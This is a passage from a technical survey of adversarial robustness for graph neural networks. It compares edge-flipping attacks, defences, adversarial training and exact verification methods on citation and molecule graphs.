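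Zhang and colleagues measure each node's robustness by the number of flips the attack uses, although this is only an upper limit because a smaller set of flips may exist. By this measure, robustness rises only loosely with the number of links a node has. The attack relabelled many nodes in Cora and Citeseer with fewer flips than half their number of neighbours. When they sorted the nodes into ten groups by robustness, the GCN was more accurate and more confident on the more robust groups.

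## Experiments on models built to resist attack

The GCNs in the experiments so far had no defences, but researchers have proposed many. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into families and then attacked seven of the best known.

### Four kinds of defence

One defence, Jaccard-GCN, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2019, cleans the graph before the network uses it. It compares the words of every two linked papers, dividing the number of words that both contain by the number that at least one contains, and deletes the link if the result does not exceed a threshold. Two papers with 20 words each, 5 of them shared, score 5/35, or 0.14. The defence works against attacks that link papers with nothing in common, as most early attacks did.

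GNNGuard keeps most links but gives less weight to those between dissimilar nodes. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of two linked nodes, drops the link if the similarity is below 0.1, and rescales the remaining similarities to get the link weights. If a node's three neighbours have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, GNNGuard drops the third link and gives the others weights of 0.56 and 0.44, before further smoothing.

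Robust averaging replaces the weighted mean over neighbours with something closer to a median. If a node's four neighbours have the values 1, 1.2, 0.8 and −9, and an attacker added the last one, the mean is −1.5 and the median is 0.9. Soft-Median-GDC, developed by Geisler and colleagues, gives each neighbour a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the median. With a typical setting, it gives about 0.95 in this example. The defence is weakest at nodes with few links, where a few false neighbours can move the median.

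Adversarial training changes neither the graph nor the architecture. The defender attacks the network throughout training and fits the weights to the attacked graphs.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes structural defences as methods of cleaning the graph's structure or relying on it less. Both need some property that separates false edges from real ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that designers often derived this property from the edges chosen by a single attack, such as Nettack. An attacker who knows the defence can choose only edges that pass the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if the attacker computes the edge flips on an undefended GCN and then applies them to the defended model, and adaptive if the attack takes the defence into account.

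### How a defence can hide the gradient

Running PGD directly on the defended model does not guarantee a strong adaptive attack. Consider a defence that rounds every entry of the adjacency matrix before passing it to an ordinary GCN:

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & a \ge \tfrac12 \\ 0 & a < \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

On a real graph all entries are already 0 or 1, so the rounding changes nothing, and the model is exactly as vulnerable as a GCN without it. But the slope of $r$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the loss has no usable gradient with respect to any edge. PGD started from the clean graph therefore never changes it, and a researcher who relied on this result would wrongly conclude that the model is perfectly robust.

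An attacker can get around this by leaving out the rounding while searching for flips and restoring it when testing them. The attacker then finds the same flips as on the undefended GCN, and they do the same damage. Athalye and colleagues had shown the same weakness in image classifiers in 2018, when they broke seven of the nine defences they examined, all seven of which relied on such obfuscated gradients.

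Real defences hide gradients less completely. Soft-Median-GDC computes distances only between a node and its existing neighbours, so an absent link has no gradient even if adding it would do harm. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore computed the distances to all nodes during the search. In GNNGuard's published code, the filtering step is placed where it suppresses the gradient for pairs below the threshold, so they moved that step. They also raised a small constant in GNNGuard from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack, because dividing by tiny numbers made the gradients unstable.

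A zero gradient can also be correct. Jaccard-GCN deletes any new link between papers that fail its test, so adding such a link really has no effect. The zero gradient steers the attacker towards links that survive, and PGD needs no change.

SVD-GCN took more work. This defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns of connection and discards the rest as noise. The patterns themselves shift when an edge changes, which makes the gradient erratic. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating through this step by approximating the effect of a perturbation $\delta A$:

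$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{LRA}$ is the low-rank approximation, and $P$ projects onto the patterns that the approximation keeps. The entry $P_{ii}$ is close to 1 if a change at node $i$ survives the approximation and close to 0 if it disappears. $W$ is fixed, so the gradient is well behaved. The surviving changes were mostly at nodes with many links, and the strongest attacks connected such nodes to one another. The first working version took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

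### Seven defences under adaptive attack

The table lists the seven defences and the main adjustment each required. Each defence was restored in full for the final test.

| Defence | How it works | Main adjustment to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes links between papers with dissimilar words | none for gradient attacks |
| SVD-GCN | uses a low-rank approximation of the graph | fixed weights in place of the approximation |
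| ProGNN | learns a cleaned graph together with the weights | gradients from several models trained with different random seeds |
| GRAND | trains on copies of the graph with randomly deleted features | same random seed in every step of a poisoning attack |
| GNNGuard | gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes | gradient restored for filtered pairs |
| RGCN | gives less weight to features with high variance | hardly any |
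| Soft-Median-GDC | averages neighbours robustly | distances to all nodes |

Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the defences before running any experiments, mostly by citation count within each family. They tuned the defences and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy. They used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five data splits and attacked every defence before and after training. Global attacks could flip up to 15 percent of the edges, or 760 on their version of Cora-ML. For attacks on single nodes, they drew 120 targets per split, each with 1 to 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many flips as the target had links.

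At each budget, only the strongest of several attacks was kept. Among global attacks made after training, PGD was almost always the strongest. For attacks on single nodes, the strongest was often a greedy search that tries every flip near the target on the defended model. This search uses no gradients, so it also serves as a check for defenses that hide theirs.

They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores all links, since a defender whose accuracy falls below that level would do better to discard the graph. The adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40 percent on average, so a defence that scored 0.5 under non-adaptive attack would typically score about 0.3. The reduction was statistically significant in 85 percent of cases. The average may understate the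 difference from the results in the original papers, because the non-adaptive global attacks were probably stronger than those in most earlier tests.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24 percent in one of the two global settings and to 9 percent in the other, when the attack flipped at most 5 percent of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage over the GCN in some settings. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML.

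These comparisons are more reliable when they show a defence to be less robust than the GCN than when they show it to be more robust. Every attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. Many researchers have refined attacks on the GCN, so its limit is probably close to the true value. A defence with a lower limit is therefore very likely less robust, but one with a higher limit may only have been tested with a weaker attack.

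The strongest edge flips differed between models. Attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, and attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC deleted more edges than usual. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred the global attacks between models on Cora-ML, the attack designed for a model did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases. Testing a model on a fixed set of perturbed graphs therefore can't replace an attack designed for that model.

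Most of the defences were too slow for larger graphs. The experiment on ogbn-arxiv used a counterpart of Jaccard-GCN for continuous features, which removes links based on cosine similarity. It seemed somewhat robust to a non-adaptive attack, but under an adaptive PRBCD attack it was slightly less accurate than the plain GCN. This result comes from a single run.

### Tests of newer defences

A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fall to a better one. SVD-GCN was originally tested against an adaptive attack designed by its inventors, which could even use fractional edges throughout the graph. The defence looked far less vulnerable in those tests than in later ones.

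Some defences from 2026 have been tested against adaptive attacks, though the tests vary in strength. *RGDM* (2026) generates additional graph structure before training. In one test, the attacker knows the defence and applies Metattack, the poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, to the final augmented graph at a perturbation rate of 25 percent. Adding RGDM to the existing model SG-GSR still improved accuracy significantly on all datasets. This attacker has unusual access because the augmented graph exists only inside the defender's training process. An outsider would have to alter the original graph in a way that still does harm after augmentation, which is a different search problem. The paper limits its claim to the tested attacks and budget.

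*GPromptShield* (2026) presents a defence for pre-trained GNNs that users adapt to new tasks, and tests it on the perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published. The collection has about 2,700 graphs, with budgets from 0 to 15 percent. Failing on any of them would show that a defence is weak, but passing shows little, because the attackers made the graphs without knowing about the new defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example that SVD-GCN, if it were invented today, would partly pass a test on the collection without the graphs made for it. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes an adaptive version of PRBCD but deliberately excludes attacks tailored to the core mechanism of each defence.

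### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because they considered it an unsolved problem that needed a paper of its own. Xu and colleagues had introduced a version based on PGD in 2019. The defender looks for weights that do well on the worst permitted graph:

$$\min_{W}\ \max_{s \in \mathcal S}\ L_{\text{train}}(s, W),$$

where $s$ contains the fractional flips and $\mathcal S$ enforces the budget, as before. Nobody can solve this exactly for a GCN, so they alternate. With the weights fixed, they take 20 PGD steps on the edges. Then they take one gradient step on the weights, using the attacked graph, and repeat the cycle 1,000 times.

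With a budget of 5 percent of the edges, this reduced the misclassification rate under PGD from 28.0 to 22.0 percent on Cora and from 36.0 to 32.2 percent on Citeseer. The error on the clean graph hardly changed, so on Cora PGD added about 4 points of error instead of 10. The next table gives the misclassification rates on Cora, in percent, when the attacker's budget differed from the one used in training.

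| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

A model trained with an attack budget of 5 percent gained 5.9 points against an attacker with the same budget, but only 0.6 points against one with twice that budget. Training at 20 percent raised the error on the clean graph by 3.2 points and protected less against smaller attacks than training at 10 percent did. The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's budget fairly well.

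### The memorisation objection

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that this kind of experiment can't measure robustness properly. In the transductive setting, the test papers and their links are already part of the training graph, and the attacker changes the graph only afterwards. A defender could therefore store the clean graph $G$ and substitute it for whatever graph arrives later:

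$$\tilde f(G') = f(G) \quad \text{for every permitted } G'.$$

No attack on the edges can change the predictions of $\tilde f$, and its accuracy is the same as that of $f$ on the clean graph. If $f$ has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, $\tilde f$ also solves the min-max problem. The attacker can leave the graph unchanged, so no model's worst-case error can be lower than its clean error, and $\tilde f$ keeps the lowest possible clean error under every attack. But the model is undesirable in practice because it also ignores every genuine new link.

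Self-training is a less obvious way for a network to memorise. According to Gosch and colleagues, earlier work on adversarial training, including that of Xu and colleagues, also used self-training, in which the defender trains a first model on the clean graph, uses it to predict labels for all unlabelled nodes, and trains a second model on these pseudo-labels. The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns what the first one predicted for them before any attack. On Cora, with a budget of 10 percent, self-training alone produced most of the gain in robustness, and adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust. The six points that Xu and colleagues reported may therefore come more from pseudo-labels than from the min-max training.

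Gosch and colleagues also produced a nearly perfect score in this flawed setting. They used GPRGNN, a network that first turns each node's features into scores $H$ and then mixes the scores of nodes up to ten steps apart:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k \hat A^k H\right).$$

The weights $\gamma_k$ are learned, so training can reduce or remove the influence of the links. After adversarial training with a budget of 100 percent of the edges, the model classified 82.0 percent of Cora's test papers correctly before an attack and 81.7 percent after a PGD attack with the same budget. The strongest of the other attacks reduced accuracy only to 80.6 percent. The network had largely learned to match each paper's words to its pseudo-label. Kipf and Welling, who trained on the words alone without pseudo-labels, classified only 55.1 percent correctly on Cora.

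### A limit on changes at each node

To rule out memorisation, Gosch and colleagues used an inductive setting, in which they removed the validation and test papers from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. The test set contained 10 percent of the papers in the graph, and the attack computed its edge flips directly on the defended model. They still allowed pseudo-labels, since these no longer covered the test papers.

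They also objected to the usual budget, because it lets a global attacker concentrate flips on a few nodes and replace their entire neighbourhoods, after which the original labels may no longer be correct. On Cora-ML, they found that most of the nodes PRBCD fooled had received more changes than they had links. They give a 5 percent budget on this graph as 798 flips, but this seems to count every link twice, since 5 percent of its 7,981 links is 399. The argument still holds with the smaller budget, because most of these nodes have fewer than three links.

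LR-BCD modifies PRBCD by limiting the number of changes at each node, usually to half its number of links, rounded down. Finding the nearest point that respects all these limits takes a lot of computation, so the attacker goes through the candidate flips from highest value to lowest and accepts each one only if the global budget and the limits of both nodes still allow it. Suppose the attacker is choosing whole edges with a global budget of 2 and a limit of one change per node, and the candidates are $v$–$a$ (0.9), $v$–$b$ (0.7) and $c$–$d$ (0.3). The attacker takes $v$–$a$, rejects $v$–$b$ because $v$ has reached its limit, and takes $c$–$d$. With the per-node limits switched off, LR-BCD did about as much damage as PRBCD, so the shortcut seems to weaken the attack only a little.

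The rounding protects the weakest nodes because it gives a paper with one link a limit of zero. The attacker can neither delete that link nor add another, and can affect the paper only through its neighbours. Such papers are the easiest targets in other experiments, and a fraudster's new account with one contact would be in the same position. LR-BCD therefore models an attacker who must not disturb any neighbourhood much, and its results provide little evidence about attacks on new or isolated nodes.

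### What robustness survived

The table gives the accuracy in percent after an attack, first for LR-BCD and then for PRBCD. The attack's budget is 25 percent of the number of links of the test papers, or about 200 flips for some 280 papers on Cora-ML. In the last column, the defender trained against the same kind of attack with a budget of 20 percent.

| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN with self-training | GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training |
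|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.9 / 44.1 | 61.7 / 52.0 | 67.6 / 60.8 | 70.0 / 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 / 38.0 | 57.0 / 46.6 | 65.5 / 54.9 | 74.4 / 69.0 |
| Citeseer | 45.3 / 38.0 | 50.8 / 45.9 | 63.7 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 64.3 |
| Pubmed | 52.8 / 39.3 | 54.0 / 42.7 | 61.8 / 50.8 | 74.7 / 68.8 |

The full defence classified 22 to 26 percentage points more papers correctly than the GCN under LR-BCD, and 22 to 31 points more under PRBCD. It lost no accuracy on the clean graph, so memorisation clearly doesn't explain all of its robustness. But much of the gain comes from the architecture and the pseudo-labels. Adversarial training added between 2 and 13 points under LR-BCD, and the smallest gain, on Cora, is within the uncertainty of an average over three splits. A GCN gained only 1 point from adversarial training on Cora, probably because its averaging rule is fixed and training can't adapt it.

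Gosch and colleagues conclude that their method beats Soft-Median-GDC. On Citeseer under LR-BCD, their method reached 70.1 percent and Soft-Median-GDC reached 61.5 percent. However, they did not give Soft-Median-GDC any pseudo-labels. In the same test, GPRGNN with pseudo-labels but no adversarial training was only 2 points ahead of Soft-Median-GDC.

The per-node limits also affected what the network learned. GPRGNN relied mainly on each node's own features and suppressed most of the information from its neighbours when trained against PRBCD, but it continued to use the graph when trained against LR-BCD. Training against an attacker without per-node limits may therefore produce a robust model that makes little use of links.

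On ogbn-arxiv, where every training paper has a label and self-training does not apply, the gain almost disappeared. Training GPRGNN against LR-BCD with a 5 percent budget raised its accuracy under that attack by 0.4 to 1.3 points but lowered its accuracy under PRBCD by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Training with a 10 percent budget looked better, because LR-BCD then needed twice as many flips to push accuracy below that of a network without links.

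Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee with high confidence that no attack within a given budget changes a prediction. The certificates apply to a randomised version of each model, which takes a vote over many copies of the graph with random edge changes, and not to the original network. On Citeseer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN had correct predictions guaranteed against three added edges for 69 percent of the papers, compared with 2 percent for the GCN. Each copy loses 60 percent of its edges and gains 1 percent of all missing ones, which adds about 20,000 random edges to a graph with 2,000 papers, several times the number of real ones. The test therefore favours models that depend little on edges.

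The ogbn-arxiv results also show that a white-box attack can miss more damaging flips. With a budget of 1 percent, LR-BCD reduced the ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy to 63.9 percent, while PRBCD reduced it only to 64.8 percent. PRBCD is allowed every set of flips that LR-BCD is, and many more, so a better attack was available to it. Testing this model with PRBCD alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least 0.9 points. Running several attacks and keeping the strongest, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did, reduces such errors but can't show how much damage a perfect search would do.

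## How close the attacks come to the best possible edge changes

Wang, Li and Zhou wrote that an attacker with true gradients can find an "(almost) optimal" perturbation. Testing this claim means comparing an attack's result with the lowest accuracy that any permitted set of flips could produce. Call that accuracy $a^*$. Nobody can find it on a graph like Cora by trying every set, but it can be bounded from both sides:

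$$a_{\text{cert}} \le a^* \le a_{\text{attack}}.$$

Let $a^*$ be the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack can cause. The accuracy left by any known attack is an upper limit on $a^*$, and the share of nodes whose correct prediction is certified against every permitted attack is a lower limit. Suppose one attack leaves 66 percent accuracy, a second leaves 53 percent, and certificates cover 20 percent of the nodes. Then $a^*$ lies between 20 and 53 percent, so the first attack is not optimal and leaves accuracy 13 to 46 points above the optimum. Failing to find a stronger attack than the second would not prove that the second is optimal.

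### A genetic search over whole edges

The strongest evidence that gradient-based attacks are not near-optimal comes from an attack that uses no gradients. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) revives the genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues used as a baseline in 2018. Each candidate solution is a list of node pairs to flip, with as many pairs as the budget allows. With the standard settings, the search runs as follows.

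1. The attacker draws 1,024 random lists. Every pair on them includes at least one of the nodes under attack.
2. He applies each list to the graph, runs the GNN and records its accuracy.
3. He picks two lists at random and takes the one with the lower accuracy as a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way.
4. He splices the parents. If $(a,b,c,d)$ and $(e,f,g,h)$ are cut in the middle, the child is $(a,b,g,h)$. EvA makes 30 cuts at random places.
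5. He replaces each entry, with a probability of 1 percent, by a new random pair. The new pair must include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
6. He keeps the best lists along with the children and returns to step 2, for 500 rounds.

EvA stores each candidate attack as a fixed-length list of edge flips, so no candidate can exceed the budget and EvA needs no projection. It also needs no rounding, because it only flips whole edges. Its objective is accuracy itself rather than a substitute loss. Its memory use grows with the number of lists times the budget, not with the number of node pairs.

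Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested inductively, as Gosch and colleagues had. Training, validation and test sets each contained 10 percent of the papers, and the budget was a share of the edges at the test papers. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML in percent, averaged over five splits. Accuracy before the attack was 81.1 percent. The last two columns are for attacks that also limit the changes at each node.

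| Budget | PRBCD | EvA | LR-BCD | EvA with per-node limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 56.1 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 | 60.1 | 54.2 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 52.9 |

With a budget of 5 percent, PRBCD caused about 41 new errors among the 281 test papers and EvA caused about 79, so PRBCD did at most 52 percent of the possible damage. At budgets up to 10 percent, EvA did more damage than PRBCD even when only EvA had to respect the per-node limits. PRBCD could have chosen any set of flips that satisfies those limits, so it missed better solutions even among these.

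The headline figure is an "∼11% additional drop in accuracy on average" compared with the best previous attack. This must mean percentage points, because the six gaps between PRBCD and EvA in the table range from 1.6 to 16.5 points and average 10.5. As a share of PRBCD's damage, EvA's extra damage would be 35 to 93 percent. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in the version of *EvA* published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

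### Where the gap is smaller

EvA's lead over PRBCD varies widely around that average, depending on the model and the graph. The widest gap was on a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With a budget of 15 percent on Cora-ML, PRBCD reduced its accuracy to 39.9 percent and EvA reduced it to 9.4 percent, which is worse than random guessing among seven classes. On Amazon-Computers, a much denser graph of products that customers buy together, EvA's lead was 4.3 points at a budget of 1 percent, 1.2 points at 5 percent and 1.9 points at 10 percent, and the last two leads are smaller than the variation between splits.

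The gap also nearly disappeared in the transductive setting, where most earlier attacks were tested. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared three attacks, including EvA and PRBCD, on a GCN trained on the whole Cora-ML graph. Under all three, accuracy fell to between 58.7 and 60.8 percent at a budget of 15 percent, and to between 56.1 and 57.4 percent at a budget of 20 percent. In the inductive test, EvA had led PRBCD by 15 and 12 points at these budgets. The reason for the difference is unclear. In the transductive test, all three attacks may have fallen short of the optimum by a similar amount, so the small gap doesn't show that they were near it.

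PRBCD's strength also varies between experiments. In an inductive test on Cora-ML with a 25 percent budget, Gosch and colleagues' PRBCD attack cut a GCN's accuracy to 38.0 percent. That is closer to EvA's 35.4 percent at a 20 percent budget than to the 47.2 percent PRBCD reached in the comparison with EvA. The budgets and trained models differ, so this result does not refute EvA's lead, but it is a good reason for independent researchers to run both attacks on the same models.

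On ogbn-arxiv, the plain genetic search did not consistently beat PRBCD. It lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points more than PRBCD at a budget of 0.1 percent and by about 1 point more at 0.5 percent, but at 1 percent it left accuracy at 66.9 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for PRBCD. EvA clearly beat PRBCD only after adding a technique called divide and conquer. The attacker splits the target nodes into groups, gives each group a share of the budget, and attacks the groups one after another, keeping all earlier flips. This lowered accuracy to 61.1 percent at a budget of 1 percent, and from 63.5 to 47.6 percent at a budget of 10 percent.

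Divide and conquer also made PRBCD much stronger on ogbn-arxiv, although EvA with divide and conquer stayed ahead. Enlarging PRBCD's block from 3 to 10 million pairs helped far less. Each group has fewer relevant pairs, so a random block probably covers a larger share of them. So on this graph, much of PRBCD's shortfall comes from how it samples pairs, and an attacker can reduce that shortfall while still using gradients.

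EvA also reduces the accuracy of defended models more than PRBCD does. With a 10 percent budget on Cora-ML, a GCN adversarially trained against PRBCD kept 64.1 percent accuracy under PRBCD but only 49.1 percent under EvA. Adversarial training still raised accuracy over ordinary training, by 5.6 points under PRBCD and 7.1 points under EvA. Testing with PRBCD alone would therefore overstate the robustness of both models, but it would still rank them in the same order as EvA.

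### How much computation each attack uses

With standard settings, EvA runs the model on 1,024 graphs in each of 500 rounds, or 512,000 graphs in total. PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. EvA therefore evaluates the model more than 800 times as often. Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede that this many evaluations may be unrealistic for some attackers.

The difference in running time is much smaller, because the attacker can combine all the candidate graphs into one large graph with unconnected parts and evaluate them together. On Pubmed, EvA matched PRBCD's results in about the same time, less than a minute, and kept improving with more time or memory. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card with far more memory than the 11 GB card that Geisler and colleagues used for most of their PRBCD attacks.

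PRBCD did not improve noticeably with blocks of up to 4 million pairs or with additional steps. EvA's lead therefore does not come only from more computation, at least when the gradient attacker uses the extra computation in these two ways. The attacker could also start PRBCD many times from different random blocks and keep the best result, or use PRBCD's result as one of EvA's starting lists. Akhondzadeh and colleagues leave such combinations of gradients and evolutionary search to future work.

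EvA's results are not optimal either. Larger populations lowered accuracy further, so its standard settings miss some harmful sets of flips. PRBCD is therefore at least as far from the optimum as it is from EvA.

### Possible causes of the gap

Gradient attacks could fall short because they optimise a substitute loss, they relax edges to fractions and then round them, flips interact, or the search stops at a local optimum. EvA's ablations, which switch its components on and off, provide fairly clear evidence about the loss. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, in percent, after genetic searches with different objectives and mutation rules. "Targeted" is the rule in step 5, and "uniform" means new pairs can come from anywhere in the graph.

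| Budget | Cross-entropy, uniform | Cross-entropy, targeted | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, targeted (EvA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80.3 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 78.9 | 72.5 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 76.9 | 68.8 | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| 15% | 75.1 | 65.3 | 44.4 | 37.7 |

A genetic search with the wrong objective is a poor attack. With cross-entropy, it did less damage than PRBCD at every budget in the table, and replacing cross-entropy with accuracy brought most of the improvement. The targeted rule matters mainly at larger budgets. (A separate comparison lists the figures in the third column as those of Dai and colleagues' algorithm, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

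PRBCD, however, already uses the tanh margin instead of cross-entropy. EvA did only slightly worse when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave it the tanh margin as its objective instead of accuracy. The substitute loss therefore explains little of the gap between EvA and PRBCD, and most of the gap must come from the search.

The ablations can't separate the other three causes, because replacing gradient steps with a genetic search removes the fractional edges, the rounding and the reliance on local gradients together. Geisler and colleagues' results suggest that fractional edges are not the main problem. Their greedy attack never keeps a fractional edge, yet on a plain GCN it did about as well as PGD when both used the tanh margin. Both attacks use gradients that estimate the effect of each edge flip alone.

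Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for cases on Cora-ML in which such gradient estimates mislead, and found several for each node they examined. In some, the gradient had the wrong sign for a single flip. In others, two flips that each lowered the loss on their own raised it when combined. They plotted a selection of these cases but did not report how often they occur, so it is hard to know how much they weaken the attack. Interactions between flips are the more likely cause of any loss in damage, because Geisler and colleagues had found that the gradient at whole edges predicts the effect of single flips in a GCN very well.

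A search can get stuck in a local optimum only if edge flips interact. If every flip added a fixed amount to the attacker's objective, he could just take the flips that add the most. Flips can interact even when their effects on a node's margin add up. Suppose a node has a margin of 3 and each of two flips lowers it by 2. Neither flip causes an error alone, but both together do, so the number of errors isn't a sum over flips. A gradient attacker who has committed his budget to other nodes would have to give up several of those flips to make room for a better combination. Akhondzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that PRBCD gets stuck in this way and that random exchanges let EvA escape.

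Starting PRBCD from EvA's final edge changes could test why it usually finds a weaker attack than EvA. If PRBCD stayed there, its usual result would be a worse local optimum of the same problem. If it moved to a set that does less damage, the problem would lie in the gradients themselves. Comparing PRBCD's loss before and after it rounds fractional edge changes to whole ones would show how much rounding weakens the attack.

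EvA and PRBCD both used most of their edge flips on nodes with few links, but EvA used more than PRBCD did on nodes with many links and large margins. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that EvA found a less obvious, better solution. But any attack that causes more errors has to target nodes beyond the weakest ones, so the pattern could be either a cause or a result of EvA's success.

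### Attacks on one node

Single-node attacks allow a cleaner comparison of PRBCD and EvA because both used the tanh margin as their objective. Accuracy would not work here because it stays at 1 until the target's label changes, so a list of edge changes that nearly works gets the same score as one that does nothing. Akhondzadeh and colleagues raised the budget from one edge to at most ten, stopping when the prediction changed. PRBCD did better with one edge, and EvA did better from two edges on. With ten edges, PRBCD still failed on 16 Cora-ML nodes and EvA on 2.

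Neither the substitute loss nor competition between nodes for the budget can explain this difference. PRBCD lost its advantage as soon as flips could interact, which fits the explanation above, although rounding also becomes harder with several edges. The 14 additional successes show that PRBCD missed existing solutions. Whether any ten flips would work for the last 2 nodes is still unknown.

A greedy attacker that tries every flip finds the best single edge change, but with a budget of two it can miss a pair of flips that work only together. Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that a greedy approach can find the optimal solution for budgets up to two, which is guaranteed only for a budget of one. Trying every combination would have been feasible for both budgets. A Cora-ML node has 2,809 possible flips among its own links and 3.9 million pairs of such flips, which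 is about the number of graphs that eight standard runs of EvA evaluate. With three edges there are 3.7 billion combinations.

### Exact solvers

To settle larger cases without trying every combination, researchers translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, compute the smallest margin an attacker can achieve between the predicted class $c^*$ and another class $c$:

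$$m(c^*,c) = \min_{A \in \mathcal P}\ \big(f_{c^*}(X,A) - f_c(X,A)\big),$$

where $\mathcal P$ contains all permitted graphs. If the minimum is positive for every $c$, the prediction is safe. Any permitted graph with a negative margin is a successful attack.

They write this as a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Each changeable edge gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and so does each ReLU, to record whether it is on or off. The solver uses branch and bound, fixing one variable at a time and calculating a lower bound on the margin over all remaining choices. If that bound is positive, no attack in that branch can succeed, so the solver skips it.

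The method's speed depends on how tight these limits are. Suppose a node sums the values of its neighbours, which are 2, 1 and 1, and an attacker could also link it to nodes with values −3, −2 and −1. If the solver ignores the budget, it has to allow for the attacker removing all the old links and adding all the new ones, which gives a sum of −6. With a budget of two flips, the lowest possible sum is $4 - 3 - 2 = -1$. Hojny and colleagues built this budget-aware calculation into SCIP, an open-source solver. On ENZYMES, a collection of 600 small protein graphs, it cut the average time from 606 to 231 seconds.

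The networks and graphs were small. For the protein graphs and for MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, the victim was a three-layer network with 16 hidden units that classified whole graphs. ENZYMES graphs average 33 nodes, and MUTAG molecules average 18. The attacker could add and delete edges, up to a total of 10 percent of the graph's edge count. In the main experiments, the attacker could change only the edges of nodes whose number of neighbours was the highest in the graph or one below it, which ruled out many possible attacks.

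Gurobi, a commercial solver, settled 5,895 of 5,915 ENZYMES cases within two hours each, and about 60 percent of these graphs were safe. On MUTAG it settled all 1,589 cases, and only 44 were safe. Each case considered only one wrong class, so a "safe" ENZYMES protein could still be misclassified as one of the other four. Hojny and colleagues left out 85 ENZYMES cases and 291 MUTAG cases (15 percent of the MUTAG total) because the solvers disagreed about the answer. These methods are exact in theory, but rounding can change the sign of a margin close to zero.

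For Cora and Citeseer, the attacker could only delete edges, up to ten in total and five per node. Hojny and colleagues explain that allowing additions would make the number of possible graphs too large. With deletions alone, only the target's existing neighbourhood matters, and the solver settled every node almost immediately. Deletions are less interesting than additions, however, because gradient attackers mostly add edges.

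*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extended the method to networks that take the mean or maximum over neighbours. Its tool, GNNev, first gives the solver only the last layer, whose inputs may take any values within their limits. If no attack works even with this freedom, the node is safe and the solver can stop. Otherwise GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again. For a three-layer network that sums over neighbours and has 32 hidden units, GNNev settled every Cora node within 40 seconds and every Citeseer node within 120 seconds, with at most two deletions allowed.

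GNNev allows additions only from a list the user supplies. Liu and colleagues sampled a few missing links for each node in their tests. A proof of safety then covers only those links, while an attacker on Cora could choose from thousands. Liu and colleagues also write that Hojny and colleagues' tool does not implement additions, which contradicts the description of the experiments on proteins and molecules.

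In their tool Roblight, Lu and colleagues replace the general-purpose solver with a quick test. For a graph in which some edges are still undecided, the test shows that an attack exists, shows that none exists, or is inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, Roblight picks an undecided edge and repeats the test with that edge present and with it absent. In the worst case, the number of tests doubles with every undecided edge. Twenty edges would need about a million tests, and checking the 2,809 possible links of a Cora-ML paper is infeasible unless the quick test rules out most of them together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Roblight outperforms GNNev.

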